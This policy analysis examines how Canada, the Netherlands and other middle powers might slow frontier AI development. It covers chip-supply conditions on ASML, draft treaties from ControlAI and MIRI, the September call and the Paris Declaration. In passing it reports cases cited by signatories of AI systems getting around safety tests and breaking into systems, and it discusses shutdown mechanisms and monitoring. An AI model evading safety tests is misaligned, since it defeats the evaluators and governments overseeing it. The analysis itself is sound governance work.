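The investment gives the government a financial interest in the AI company Cohere, whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dislikes the current proposals. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September, he also asked Washington to relax competition law so that companies could cooperate on safety. paNOW's *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026) reports that Gomez called this request a red flag and accused a few Silicon Valley companies of trying to "pull up the ladder behind them". He also said that estimates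 such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction are gut feelings, which is a fair criticism of the numbers but doesn't show that the risk is small. Carney said at Mila that businesses and governments would gain more control over their data "the bigger and faster Cohere can scale up".

The government's support for LawZero fits best with a slowdown, because extra time would be worth more if researchers had a promising way to use it. In September, Canada and Germany announced up to $300 million for LawZero's work on AI that is trustworthy from the start.

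Canada might also lose less from a slowdown than its enthusiasm for AI suggests. Under its strategy, the government hopes to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034 and to add 3 per cent to GDP. Most firms that don't use AI could start with existing models. Of all non-users, 78 per cent told Statistics Canada that they do not see how AI would help with what they sell, and a more capable model would not necessarily change their minds. A two-year pause at the frontier would delay only the part of the GDP gain that depends on better models.

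### Has anyone in Canada asked for a slowdown?

Neither the national strategy nor the Davos speech asks for one. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, said in September that the growing appetite for regulation was a "good thing". Asked whether AI poses an existential risk, he said the government takes all risks seriously. Earlier in the year, he told MPs that "sovereignty is a form of safety" (House of Commons, *Evidence*, 2026). Storing data in Canada rather than abroad may make it safer, but a Canadian data centre offers no protection if an American company loses control of its AI.

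Some members of parliament have gone much further than ministers. The *Campaign Statement* of ControlAI, an advocacy group, asks Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs, so the Bloc has come closer than any other Canadian party to asking for a halt. The campaign's page lists 12 other supporters: three Liberal MPs, four Conservative MPs, one independent MP and four senators. The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Steven Guilbeault and Jonathan Wilkinson, are all former cabinet ministers.

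Support from four political camps is unusual, and it has come quickly. ControlAI says it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. But a politician risks very little by signing a short statement. The statement does not specify what Canada should offer the United States and China, or threaten them with, to get them to negotiate. The Bloc, which runs candidates only in Quebec, cannot form a government.

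Parliament's committees have been more cautious. In June, the Senate's social affairs committee called for a comprehensive AI law with an independent regulator and mandatory testing before deployment, the mildest way to slow AI. It left "emergency planning to mitigate the threat of superintelligence" to a later phase of its study. Its final report is due by the end of 2026.

The AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy told the House of Commons ethics committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its own soil. Canada could do this without anyone's permission. A domestic ban would have little direct effect, because the companies closest to superintelligence are elsewhere, but it would make a Canadian call for a worldwide ban more consistent. It would also stop developers from moving to Canada to escape stricter American rules.

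The public might support a firmer position. The strategy reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity, and that 36 per cent think it harms society while 34 per cent think it does good. *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that David Krueger, an AI researcher in Montreal, thinks even a slowdown would not be enough.

### Exposure to American retaliation

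In 2024 Canada sent about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States. These exports were worth around US$410 billion, or 18 per cent of Canadian GDP. American goods exports to Canada were worth about US$350 billion, or 1.2 per cent of American GDP. Relative to GDP, Canada therefore had about 15 times as much export trade at risk.

Canada and the United States are already in a trade war. According to a PBS report that Oweke cites, the United States charges tariffs of 50 per cent on $20 billion of Canadian products, about a twentieth of what Canada sells to it. If wider retaliation cut Canadian exports to the United States by a tenth, Canada would lose annual sales equal to 1.8 per cent of its GDP. Canada's income would fall by less, because many exports contain imported parts and some firms would find other customers.

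Two episodes from 2025 show how quickly American pressure can work. In March, Ontario put a 25 per cent surcharge on the electricity it sells to three American states. Trump threatened to double the tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge the day after it took effect. In June, Trump broke off trade talks because of a Canadian tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. A demand that American AI companies slow down would threaten much more of their income than the tax did.

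The United States could also restrict Canada's access to American technology. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 85 per cent of Canada's public cloud market, according to an estimate reported by Global News. The US government could also repeat its June ban on foreigners using Anthropic's models. Cohere offers some protection against losing access to American models, but it would offer much less if the United States stopped the sale of Nvidia's chips.

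Canada does have one very strong means of retaliation, its oil. Canada supplies about 60 per cent of American crude imports, and many refineries in the Midwest would have trouble replacing Canadian crude. But cutting off the oil would devastate Alberta's economy, and a federal government that tried it might face a constitutional crisis. Few Canadians would accept that to secure a waiting period between AI models.

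Canada's remaining means of influence is diplomacy, and its best precedent is the treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. Canada invited other governments to negotiate the ban in 1996, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa the following year. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but the treaty still did a great deal of good because many of its members had used or made mines. A similar treaty on superintelligence would achieve much less without the United States and China, because few of the other signatories could build superintelligence anyway.

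### Canada and the Netherlands compared

| | Canada | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Main assets | Researchers, LawZero, Cohere, electricity, uranium; seats in the G7 and G20 | ASML's EUV machines; a vote in the EU |
| Effect of withholding them | Almost none on frontier AI | Fewer new AI chips after a year or more |
| Vulnerability | Goods exports to the US worth 18% of GDP; American cloud services and chips | Goods exports to the US worth about 3% of GDP; American parts for ASML; American military protection |
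| Domestic interests | Cohere, data-centre investors and provinces that want them | ASML and its suppliers |
| Stated position | Common testing standards and a technology stability board | Common testing standards and freedom to decide on ASML's exports |
| Has the government asked for a slowdown? | No | No |

Canada could ask for a slowdown more easily than the Netherlands in one respect, because it would not have to give up exports like ASML's. But it is far more exposed to American tariffs and has no EU to share the cost of a dispute.

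## Proposals to make chip supply conditional and to build a coalition

Neither the Canadian nor the Dutch government has asked for a slowdown, so the detailed plans for one come from campaigners and researchers. Under the simplest plan, which needs only the Netherlands to act, ASML would keep delivering machines, but only to fabs whose customers accept limits on AI development. Other plans rely on a treaty, so that many countries share the cost and any retaliation.

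### The idea of conditional supply

The idea predates ChatGPT. In *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, the American columnist Matthew Yglesias (2022) asked why AI companies that feared their own technology took so few precautions and did not even "air-gap" their computers (physically disconnect them from other networks). He blamed competition, because a careful company would fall behind its rivals. An American law could make every American company careful, but Chinese companies might then win the race. Yglesias thought ASML might offer a solution, since fabs needed its EUV machines to make modern chips.

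Conditions on the supply of EUV machines would have a limited effect on China, because ASML has never delivered one there and Chinese fabs have no EUV supply to lose. The conditions would bind TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and through them Nvidia and the American AI companies. They would affect Chinese developers only when those developers used chips made abroad.

In online discussions, supporters later turned the idea into a rule under which ASML would service only fabs that let only compliant AI companies use their chips. An AI company can move to a country with looser laws, but it would still need chips there. Sceptics replied that ASML could move too. That would take a long time, because much of its workforce and many of its suppliers are near Veldhoven, but hinting at a move can still influence Dutch policy. In 2024, after ASML suggested it might expand abroad, the Dutch government promised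 €2.5 billion for housing, transport and education around Eindhoven.

A forum post called *The EU could hold AI capabilities development hostage if they wanted to* adds Zeiss's optics to the things Europe could withhold, and concludes that new frontier models need an "implicit sign-off from the EU". In practice, the Dutch government would have to decide on ASML's exports and the German government on Zeiss's.

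On 13 December 2025, about 25 people protested in Amsterdam for a version of this rule. PauseAI (2025), the campaign group that organised the protest, wants ASML to supply only customers who:

- commit to a moratorium on superintelligence through binding agreements
- let an independent commission verify that they comply
- require the same of their own business customers.

The last demand matters most, because ASML sells to chipmakers, none of which is a leading AI developer. PauseAI expects medical research, climate modelling and other beneficial uses of AI to continue.

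### How the condition would pass along the supply chain

A Dutch export licence binds only ASML, so each company would have to pass the condition on to the next one by contract:

1. The Dutch government makes ASML's licence depend on the condition, and ASML writes it into its contract with TSMC.
2. TSMC makes AI chips only for designers that accept the condition, such as Nvidia.
3. Nvidia sells only to server makers and cloud companies that accept it.
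4. The cloud companies rent chips only to AI developers that have promised to respect the limits and admit inspectors.
5. If inspectors find a breach, the cloud company cuts off the developer. If it refuses, Nvidia cuts off the cloud company, and so on back to ASML.

The Arab League's boycott of Israel worked in a similar way. Its members refused to deal with Israel, with companies that helped Israel's economy, and with companies that dealt with those companies. In 1977 the US Congress forbade American companies to comply. Congress could also forbid them to comply with a Dutch condition, and Nvidia would then have to break either American law or its contract with TSMC.

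TSMC might refuse even without such a law. If Nvidia rejected the condition, TSMC could drop Nvidia and immediately lose one of its largest customers, or keep Nvidia and get no new EUV machines, while its existing machines kept working. The second option would hurt much less for the first year or two. A threat to stop servicing the existing machines would be harder to resist, but carrying it out would also cut the supply of phone and computer chips.

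If Nvidia and its customers accepted the condition, ASML would lose no sales and phone makers would lose no chips, which makes a condition more attractive than a ban. The need for their agreement also favours modest conditions, since AI companies would accept a 60-day wait between models far more readily than a moratorium.

Chips become harder to track with each sale. In 2024, analysts found a processor made by TSMC inside an AI chip from Huawei, which TSMC had stopped supplying in 2020. TSMC then cut off Sophgo, a Chinese design company that had ordered a matching processor. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. If TSMC could not identify who was behind an order that American rules required it to refuse, it would find it even harder to identify who rents its chips from a cloud company three years later.

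Small losses at each sale could add up to a lot of chips outside the rules. Suppose sellers pass the condition on through four sales, and 99 per cent of the chips stay within the rules each time. About 4 per cent then end up outside them (1 − 0.99⁴). If fabs make 10 million AI chips a year, that is about 390,000 chips, enough for three training runs of 100,000 chips each if one buyer could collect them. If 90 per cent stay within the rules at each sale, about a third end up outside them.

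AI companies would also need to know exactly what they had promised. In the interview published by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Leicht calls a ban on superintelligence "incredibly underspecified". AI already exceeds human ability at some tasks, and a developer could get around a ban on AI that beats humans at everything by keeping its model bad at one thing. Leicht is more sympathetic to banning closed loops in which AI improves AI too quickly for anyone to supervise.

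The commission would have to check compliance at the AI companies whichever rule it chose, because a wafer order doesn't show how anyone will train a model. Its inspectors would need access to data centres, most of which are in the United States. The US government could refuse to let them in, so a condition that only one small country wants would need American consent to work properly.

### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

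*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI, tries to do without that consent at first. It starts from the race model, in which a middle power's main alternative is to ally with a superpower and hope for a good outcome. Members would follow rules against developing superintelligence and accept inspections. The draft refers to existing proposals for these rules and concentrates on how to pressure non-members to join.

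Members would control exports of AI-related hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. An AI company outside the coalition would therefore lose customers as well as suppliers. One precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members may not trade the most dangerous chemicals with countries that have not joined.

Members would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on the penalty for each breach, so an offender would know what to expect. The penalties would increase with the danger, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and, as the last economic step, complete isolation. All members would act at the same time, so the offender could not easily blame one country.

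In extreme cases, members could also claim a right of self-defence. The proposal treats the most dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack. It argues that nuclear rivals can deter each other indefinitely, but a race to superintelligence would have a single winner.

International law gives this claim little support. The United Nations Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments also accept it against an attack that is about to happen, but the traditional test requires a need so urgent that it leaves no time to deliberate. A training run that lasts months would hardly meet that test. A treaty among middle powers also could not take away the rights of a state that had not signed it. The United States would probably regard a strike on one of its data centres as an act of war.

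The drafters hope never to need such a strike, because a large enough coalition could change what the superpowers want. If either China or the United States joined, the other would face sanctions from it as well as from the middle powers. Each would therefore have a reason to join before the other did. But this would also make the coalition look hostile to Washington, since its strongest threat would be to side with Beijing.

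The drafters acknowledge that all this depends on acting early, because a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

### How the entry threshold works

The treaty would take effect once its signatories had at least 20 per cent of both the world's GDP and its population. These thresholds are meant to be high enough to put real pressure on the superpowers, but low enough to reach without a superpower signing. Until then, signatories could show they were willing to act, without yet having to impose sanctions or bear the full burden.

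The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, had a similar design. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of those chemicals, and it restricted trade with non-members.

An invented example shows how much of the free-rider problem a threshold can solve. Suppose there are ten equal middle powers, and any six of them can slow AI by acting together. Each of the ten would gain 3 per cent of a year's GDP from the slowdown, whether or not it took part. Taking part would cost a country 2 per cent in lost trade and American retaliation. Without a threshold, a country that acts first might pay 2 per cent and get nothing. With a threshold of six, it pays only if five others have signed, and its net gain is then 1 per cent.

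The seventh country still has a reason to stay out, because it would get the 3 per cent gain without paying the 2 per cent cost. Any of the first six might also hold back in the hope that another country would take its place. The treaty's trade restrictions address this. If they cost an outsider more than 2 per cent of GDP, the seventh country does better by joining.

Neither the threshold nor the trade restrictions would make up for ASML's lost sales, so the other members would still have to compensate the Netherlands. The treaty could make those payments compulsory so that no member could leave them to the others.

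### Who could reach 20 per cent

The next table uses rounded estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

| Coalition | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| EU alone | 18% | 5% |
| EU, Japan, UK, Canada, South Korea and Australia | 30% | 9% |
| The same, plus India | 34% | 27% |
| The same without India, plus Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% |
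| EU and India only | 22% | 23% |

America's rich allies would easily pass the GDP test, but they have fewer than half the people they need. Adding more rich democracies barely helps. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, considered a group of 14 larger democracies with 844 million people, only about 10 per cent of the world's population.

India's membership alone would solve the problem. Without it, the rich allies would need at least four other populous countries, which would probably have little in common on AI. CEPS treats India as a special case because it has the world's largest population but has become less democratic under Narendra Modi. India also wants economic growth and has no chokepoint like ASML, so it might expect to gain more from cheap American AI than from a treaty against it.

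Because of the threshold, Washington would also know which country to win over. If the rich allies had signed and India was about to, the United States could stop the treaty from taking effect by making India a good enough offer, without having to confront the whole coalition.

Another weakness of the threshold is that GDP and population are poor measures of who controls chips. The EU and India could bring the treaty into force by themselves. They would control ASML's machines and Zeiss's mirrors, but not TSMC's fabs in Taiwan or South Korea's memory production. Adding Taiwan and South Korea would raise the coalition's share of world population by less than 1 percentage point but greatly increase its power over AI. The Montreal Protocol's threshold was based on consumption of the harmful chemicals. A closer equivalent for AI would require members to control set shares of the world's lithography,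 chip fabrication and memory production.

### A treaty led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes starting with the United States and China in its draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. MIRI therefore wants nearly every country to join eventually, and expects most to follow if the United States and China lead.

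MIRI's limits are much more precise than PauseAI's moratorium. The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². The ban is strict enough to have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second per chip, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach the monitoring limit and about five years to reach the ban. Inspectors could therefore concentrate on larger clusters.

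In a separate post, MIRI answers the objection that a country outside the agreement could build superintelligence anyway. It argues that partial adoption can work if members control advanced chips, fabs and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not buy new chips or rent time on members' chips, and the chips they already had would gradually wear out. Members' citizens could not help with banned research abroad. Countries that joined would get access to supervised computing power, and the poorer ones would get technical help. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its chip clusters.

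The post names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants alongside the two superpowers. Its argument lends some support to the idea of a coalition of middle powers, because one that included the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan would control most of the supply of new AI chips. But without the United States, the coalition would not control the companies that design the chips or most of the data centres that use them. It could slow the growth of computing power but could not inspect the places where companies train frontier models.

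MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares its proposed agreement to the wartime alliance between the Western powers and the Soviet Union, rivals that united against a greater danger. The agreement also relies less on deterrence than the middle-power treaty does. The paper expects some governments and companies to pursue superintelligence whatever the penalty, and concludes that the coalition must make it impossible for them to succeed. If that is right, a middle-power coalition that can only penalize those who try will probably fail.

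The wartime comparison has a weakness that MIRI partly acknowledges. Germany had already invaded the Soviet Union when it joined the alliance, whereas many leaders still doubt that superintelligence is a threat at all. MIRI hopes the danger will become clear in time, but the longer governments wait for that, the harder an agreement will be to enforce.

Both treaties allow force as a last resort. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. The threat would be much more credible if the American and Chinese militaries backed it.

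The main difficulty with MIRI's plan is getting the United States and China to agree. Rendall and colleagues point out that plans for international control of AI face some of the same obstacles as earlier plans for atomic energy. In 1946, for example, the Soviet Union rejected the American Baruch Plan, partly because of its inspections. In the United States, a treaty would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Leicht doubts that a broad movement against AI would hold together long enough to negotiate one, because people worried about jobs or data centres might lose interest once they had won a simple domestic ban. He also thinks the United States would want China to slow its progress in chipmaking and its adoption of AI, and inspectors could hardly verify either.

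ControlAI, which helped to write the middle-power treaty, also wants American leadership. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, ControlAI's founder, Miotti (2026), asks the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an agreement. The group still thinks two or three highly motivated middle powers could start the process, even if their main achievement was to persuade Washington.

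### Leicht's objections

Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* (January 2026) argues against the whole idea of using middle powers to influence American AI companies. He calls the treaty's account of what this would take "admirably honest" and thinks it shows that the plan is hopeless.

Leicht describes the treaty as an all-in strategy with "no off-ramps and great rewards for defection". Once members had sanctioned the United States, they could not easily back down without showing that their other threats were empty. Washington could also offer each member lower tariffs, more chips or guaranteed access to models in return for leaving. He considers the treaty almost impossible for a group of countries with such different politics.

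The tariff disputes of 2025 support him. Britain reached its own deal with President Trump in May, and Japan, the EU and South Korea reached separate deals within about a week of one another in late July. *Why Middle Power Coalition Strategies Fail Against Great Powers* (2025) describes the failure to respond jointly as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country did better by giving in, although all might have done better by resisting together. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* finds that middle powers cooperate when their interests overlap but do not form a bloc.

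Leicht also argues that foreign attempts to regulate American AI companies have stopped working. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and he expects companies to ask the US government for help whenever a rule becomes a real burden. Such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention and mid-level officials could settle the details. Now that leaders everywhere consider AI vital to their economies and security, he sees no way Washington would let another country decide how Americans develop it.

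Leicht believes that pursuing the treaty also does harm. In Washington, opponents of AI regulation already dismiss it as "European-style". If the treaty became well known, Americans could accuse safety advocates of using foreign governments to get around American voters, and he thinks they would be right to take offence.

At home, advocates would be asking governments short of money and influence to use both on a global cause. Advocates who did this would lose credibility on subjects where governments need their expertise, such as defences against AI-assisted crime. Leicht would rather they worked on those subjects, and he thinks the AI safety movement has too few capable people for both kinds of work. He adds that middle powers might one day influence AI development, but only if they first become stronger by pursuing their own interests.

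Leicht does see a use for ASML in bargaining. In the interview, he suggests that a coalition building its own frontier model could threaten to limit the supply of chipmaking equipment unless the United States sold it enough AI chips. But in his essay he calls using the same leverage to halt AI "economically suicidal". Washington would give up far less by selling some chips to allies than by abandoning its lead in AI.

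### Which objections survive

Critics have raised some of these problems with the treaty's drafters in online discussions. One argued that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept almost any economic cost to get it first. A drafter replied that the treaty included a right of self-defence for this reason, and that economic measures could also slow the superpowers while middle powers strengthened their military deterrence.

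This is a weak reply. The same group had argued in its race model that nuclear threats by middle powers would be hard to believe. Agreed red lines would make the trigger clearer, but attacking a nuclear-armed superpower would be just as ruinous for the attacker.

Another criticism was that Washington could press members one at a time, even if they had promised to share the costs of retaliation. The drafter accepted the point, which the first version had not addressed, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that left. Their effectiveness would depend on where a country trades. The Netherlands sends about 70 per cent of its goods exports to other EU countries, so its European partners could threaten it with larger trade losses than Washington could. Canada depends so heavily on the American market that no likely penalty from the coalition would outweigh American pressure.

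The penalties would be hard to design even in Europe. EU law forbids trade barriers between members, so the other members could not embargo the Netherlands if it resumed EUV deliveries. They would have to give the EU power over export licences or pay the Dutch to stay in the coalition. The United States could also threaten to withdraw military protection, which the rest of the EU could not quickly replace. Leicht's objection about defection is therefore very strong against a worldwide coalition and somewhat weaker against one built around the EU.

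The lack of a way to end sanctions is easier to fix. Sanctions could expire after a fixed period unless members renewed them, or the treaty could state the conditions for ending them. But the easier it is for members to stop, the more an opponent will be tempted to wait, so a coalition that promised only two years of sanctions would deter a superpower much less than one that set no end date.

A backlash in Washington has probably become less likely since Leicht wrote. American AI workers and the head of Anthropic have publicly asked for ways to slow AI, so opponents cannot plausibly call the idea purely European. A foreign ultimatum could still revive that accusation and embarrass the Americans who want a slowdown. The risk of backlash is therefore a stronger argument against threats and sanctions than against diplomacy for a treaty.

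Leicht's warning about credibility at home is less convincing so far. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned about superintelligence and called for binding limits, which suggests that some lawmakers will listen to advocates. But signing did not require them to support sanctions against the United States, and Leicht expects the resistance to come when advocates ask for sacrifices.

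The drafter's final answer to the problem of defection was that leaders must deeply believe in the danger. A government would be hard to tempt if it expected superintelligence to end its country's independence even if everything else went well, but few governments seem to expect that. Alfour, another of the treaty's drafters, has called the idea of one country taking the lead on its own "quite unconceivable right now".

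## What middle powers have agreed on frontier AI so far

The proposed treaties are still drafts, and the texts governments have signed are much milder. In September 2026, about twenty countries called for better control of frontier AI. In November, a smaller group of countries agreed on common safety practices with several AI companies. Canada and the Netherlands signed both texts, neither of which mentions chips, chipmaking equipment or trade penalties.

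### The September call

The first text began when Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, started contacting other leaders after people inside the AI companies warned about the speed of development. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) quotes him explaining that governments would have stepped in if the heads of three arms makers had admitted they were losing control of their products.

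On 21 September, Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published the result, President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories point to recent cases in which AI systems got around safety tests and broke into real-world systems. They make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
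2. Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first list had 22 names, from 20 countries and the European Commission (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. The list was still open, so another leader may have signed by then, or one of the counts may be wrong. The signatories included Germany, Spain, Australia, Singapore, Türkiye, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed.

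None of the three demands is binding. Mandatory testing before release could delay a model by weeks, but the demand is addressed to companies, and only a government can make testing compulsory. For most frontier models, that would have to be the American or Chinese government, or one that controls a market where the developer wants to sell. Common standards and incident reports would not slow development by themselves, but they would help a government that had already decided to act.

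The third demand comes closest to a slowdown, because states that met when a model crossed a threshold could agree to pause. The signatories do not specify the thresholds, who would measure them or what the states would do after meeting. They ask UN members only to "explore" the idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, opened in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it. An AI agency that took as long would open in spring 2030.

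It is unclear whether even the call's two founders want a slowdown. Stubb said in the announcement that countries could respond to AI in three ways, and that cooperation was the right one. In the Finnish text, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the other two are to compete or to withdraw. The Norwegian version, quoted in NRK's *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), has "slow the development" instead of "withdraw". Støre came closer to supporting a slower pace, saying that the most advanced models must develop at a speed that lets people keep control of them.

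NRK also asked Norway's digital minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what a call like this changes. He conceded the question was fair, but said governments had little choice except to use every diplomatic means they had, because a few companies in a few countries controlled the leading research.

### The Paris Declaration

Companies as well as governments signed the second text. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that about 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The list of signatories that the Prime Minister of Canada published that day has six governments and ten companies. By the next day, the list in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) had nine of each. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined Bahrain, Canada,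 Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer listed.

The large American companies that signed are Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face and three smaller European firms also signed, but Google and Meta did not.

The wording also differs slightly. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas where the participants want quick results. The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", which is important to anyone who hopes to build a treaty on the declaration later.

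| Commitment | Could it slow development? | Does it bind anyone? | Who would enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common framework for evaluating models and managing risks | Only if a bad result had consequences, and the text sets none | No | Nobody |
| Publishing evaluation results that are not sensitive | Hardly | No | Nobody, though outsiders could notice gaps |
| Complying with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise | Yes, where the standards are strict | Only through national law | Each country's authorities |
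| Clarifying who is liable for large-scale damage | Somewhat, if developers feared large claims | Not until parliaments pass laws | Courts |
| Mechanisms to shut models down, including in training | It makes a pause easier but does not require one | No | The developer itself |
| Support for independent evaluation | Briefly, if evaluators find a serious problem | No | The developer itself |
| Sharing warnings and reports of serious incidents | Indirectly, by giving governments reasons to act | No | Nobody so far |
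| Safe channels for whistleblowers | Indirectly, for the same reason | Not until governments set them up | National authorities and courts |

The commitment on shutdowns goes furthest. Developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" for operations within their control, "including during training and internal use", which testing before release would not cover. However, the declaration lets each developer decide when to use the mechanisms. The commitment also cannot cover copies of open-weight models that other people have downloaded and are running themselves. The developers acknowledge that users can strip the safeguards from such models, but promise no particular remedy.

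The declaration puts more conditions on independent evaluation, which developers will support "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that doesn't already let outside evaluators in can argue that its arrangements are different. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth. Stanciuc notes that it also sets no shared limits on risk, so two developers could test for the same danger, get the same result and make opposite decisions about release.

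A public promise can still have legal effects. In the United States, for example, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and might treat a broken safety promise as deception. Enforcing the declaration would then be left to the US government, which did not sign it.

### Who is in these coalitions

Twenty-four countries have signed at least one of the texts, counting the first 20 signatories in September and the nine in Paris. Together they have about a quarter of the world's GDP and about 9 per cent of its population. If they all joined the proposed middle-power treaty, they would meet its GDP threshold but fall far short of its population threshold.

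The signatories are much stronger on lithography. The Netherlands, home of ASML, and Germany, home of Zeiss, signed the September call. Japan, another important supplier, signed the Paris Declaration. Taiwan and South Korea signed neither. The signatories could therefore discuss restricting supplies with most of the countries whose help they would need, but they have not put the subject in writing. The Dutch government was lobbying against the MATCH Act when it signed the Paris Declaration, and mentioning withholding machines would have undermined its argument that ASML's trade should continue.

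### The United Nations, the G20 and national institutes

Two days after the September call, France held a meeting on AI as that month's chair of the UN Security Council. Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for states to assess frontier models and verify one another's compliance.

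Sam Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems unless they have strong evidence that they can keep them aligned, monitored and safe. Taken literally, this would require developers to provide that evidence before training begins. That is stricter than anything in the Paris Declaration, which OpenAI signed less than seven weeks later. Altman did not say who would judge the evidence.

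The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, so in principle it could order a slowdown. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, as can Russia, France and the United Kingdom. The Council is therefore useful for publicising a proposal but not for imposing it on a superpower.

The United Kingdom wants to use the G20 instead. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he hoped to broker a global AI agreement during the British presidency, and Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the British government intends to take international norms for AI to the G20 in 2027. Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced government testers of frontier models, and both the United States and China belong to the G20. But the G20 decides by consensus, so any member could block an agreement. The Netherlands is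 not a member, although the EU is, and Taiwan could not expect an invitation.

Several governments are also building their own expertise. Rob Jetten supports creating a Dutch AI safety institute and wants a coalition of European countries to move faster on international rules, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN* (2026). An institute would help the Netherlands more than most countries, because if the government ever refused ASML an export licence over AI risk, a court would ask for evidence of that risk. At present the government would have to rely largely on foreign researchers and the AI companies for that evidence.

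Norway will make the safety of frontier AI its main priority when it chairs Nordic and Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026). On 12 November, Norway also agreed with Britain to share methods for testing advanced models. Like the larger texts, this agreement is voluntary, and the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no rights or obligations under international or domestic law. Most of the agreement's other items are about promoting AI, including in defence.

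### The American and Chinese responses

The American government has attended these meetings but opposed the idea behind them. At the Security Council, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris meeting, but the United States did not sign.

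The US government prefers commitments that companies make to it directly. At the end of September, AI executives signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) describes it as "morally binding", and Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts it with European law. As written, though, the accord resembles the Paris Declaration in that the companies themselves judge whether they are keeping their commitments.

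President Trump was blunter on November 19, ten days after the Paris meeting. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". His position leaves room for testing and for sharing information about incidents, but very little for a foreign rule that delays an American model.

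China has been friendlier in tone. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for more international cooperation and equal weight for development and security. In 2025 China proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, and it might well support a UN body in which it had enough influence. In *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, Capri (2026) warns that Beijing uses the UN to promote Chinese standards and companies, and that neither superpower lets safety override its own interests. China signed neither the September call nor the Paris Declaration.

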